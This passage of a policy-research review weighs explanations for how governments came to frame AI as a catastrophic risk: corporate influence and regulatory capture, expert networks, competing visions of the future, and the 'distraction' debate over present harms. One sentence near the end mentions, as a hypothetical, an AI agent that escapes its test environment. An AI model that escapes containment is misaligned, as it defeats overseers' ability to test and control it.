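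Even when an official document acknowledges a source, that source may not have influenced the text. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love suggests they did so to protect their rules in court. Governments that list company commitments among the foundations of a summit declaration may be doing so out of politeness.

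Research on rulemaking in general has not settled how much influence public comments have. Early studies found little sign that businesses had an unfair advantage. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues used better data and found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Automated comparisons of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what agencies decide.

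Tran and colleagues could not make that comparison for AI, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. Officials may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), took a broader approach, searching news articles for signs of capture and counting 249 instances. Attempts to shape the public narrative were among the most common, along with violations and disputed readings of existing law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched articles from around the time of large AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence. The count cannot show how often companies succeed, because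 journalists are more likely to report a company that bends a rule than one that fails to persuade a ministry.

Birhane and colleagues found that the most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These are closer to the American government's arguments at the Paris summit than to the short list of catastrophic risks. Companies disagree with one another about risk, so their influence could have pushed governments away from the list as well as towards it, which a study that treats "industry" as a single group would miss.

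### Networks of experts

Political scientists call a network of specialists an epistemic community if its members share beliefs about a problem and standards for judging evidence, and if officials turn to them for advice. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to AI safety in 2024. They studied the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and traced much of its thinking to effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They argue that the community's members can keep contributing to the debate from the companies, universities and policy organisations where they work.

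This work shows how a vocabulary could spread without corporate lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier version of it as an example of a special interest that can influence policy in different ways from industry. The work does not trace a particular phrase from the community into a government text, whereas bloggers did so for the twenty words in the British definition of frontier AI.

The influence of experts is also hard to separate from that of companies. Leach lists Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, so the same testimony could be evidence that developers and governments drew on the same experts or evidence of company influence. Some critics of the industry have ties to it as well. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of such critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a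 large share had.

The Senate hearings suggest that experts can have access to lawmakers without getting the policy they want. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Senator Blumenthal's view of the danger was close to theirs. He took extreme risks seriously and thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But at the hearing where both men testified, he rejected a pause as unrealistic, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen".

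### Stories about the future

Some researchers study the larger stories into which people fit a risk. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely held vision of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the idea to compare three texts from groups that disagree about AI:

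- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute**, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, wants international coordination to halt or strictly regulate AI development, with an "off switch" in place.
- **Marc Andreessen**, a technology investor, believes that more technology can solve any material problem and treats excessive regulation as the threat.
- **The Distributed AI Research Institute**, which studies harms to marginalised people, wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems.

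Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story presents the future as more or less fixed and so makes fewer policies seem reasonable. This fits the first two texts better than the third, from the Distributed AI Research Institute. They describe critical scholars in general as fatalistic, but they read the institute's text as treating AI as something people can reshape or reject.

Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text for each group, chosen for its prominence, so their comparison can clarify what the groups believe but not how those beliefs spread. They also do not trace any of the three stories into a law or a declaration.

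Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that each kind of organisation framed its concerns differently, and that organisations often disagreed with lawmakers about the right form of legal oversight. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to take the lead, although their plans varied with their politics and economies.

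The four-country study is some of the best evidence for state interest, because the governments had very different relations with American technology companies and the study came out a year before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. However, the governments agreed that AI was important, not on a list of its dangers. A government that already sees AI as a strategic technology may be more willing to accept a warning that it is also a strategic threat, but the study does not test that.

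### The distraction argument

When critics object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, they could mean either that people who hear about extinction worry less about harms like bias or fraud, or that lawmakers spend their limited time on extinction and have less left for those harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect people's concern about its risks in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

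This is good evidence against the first claim, at least for headlines and their short-term effects. It cannot settle the second, because a person can worry about both biased hiring software and rogue AI, while a parliamentary committee with only six hearing dates has to leave some topics out. The experiments also cannot show how years of warnings affect research budgets, or how a minister behaves when scientists and chief executives are pressing for action on one kind of risk.

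The six Senate hearings are a small example of how lawmakers divide their time. One dealt with journalism and another with election deepfakes, so present harms had a place on the agenda, but none was devoted to policing, employment or the environment. According to Leach, lawmakers set present harms aside mostly because of the promise of future benefits. If that is right, critics who blame warnings of extinction may be wrong about the main cause.

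Government bodies have sometimes dropped present harms from their work, but it is unclear whether concern about extinction was the reason. When the British institute stopped working on bias in 2025, the government cited security and crime to explain its new name. To test the second claim properly, researchers would have to compare the time and money lawmakers gave to present harms before and after they took up extreme risks, and rule out other causes such as a change of government.

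The extreme risks could be real even if discussing them distracted lawmakers from other harms. The distraction argument is about priorities, and judging those requires estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. The same remedy can also address both concerns. A duty to report incidents, for example, could reveal both a discriminatory system and an agent that escapes its test environment.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

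None of these studies tests all four explanations against one another. Leach comes closest to testing whether the order of events fits company influence, because the hearings have dates and named speakers, but the quotations give mixed results. Tran and colleagues tested only information capture, one form of company influence. Ahmed and colleagues do not show whether governments change their wording after hiring or consulting safety experts.

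Common evidence is the explanation that has had the least attention. It assumes that different bodies read the same research, which is not always true. A study by Furnas and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties cite largely different scientific papers. Only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. AI policy may be an exception, since governments from both sides of politics have relied on the same developers' test results.

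A better test would follow a list of terms through successive drafts and record who used each one first. It would also include governments that have little contact with developers, and proposals that governments rejected. Counting only the accepted proposals can make almost any group look powerful. For example, if developers suggest 40 phrases for a new law and 12 appear in the final text, while universities suggest 40 and 11 appear, the developers were only slightly more successful than the universities.
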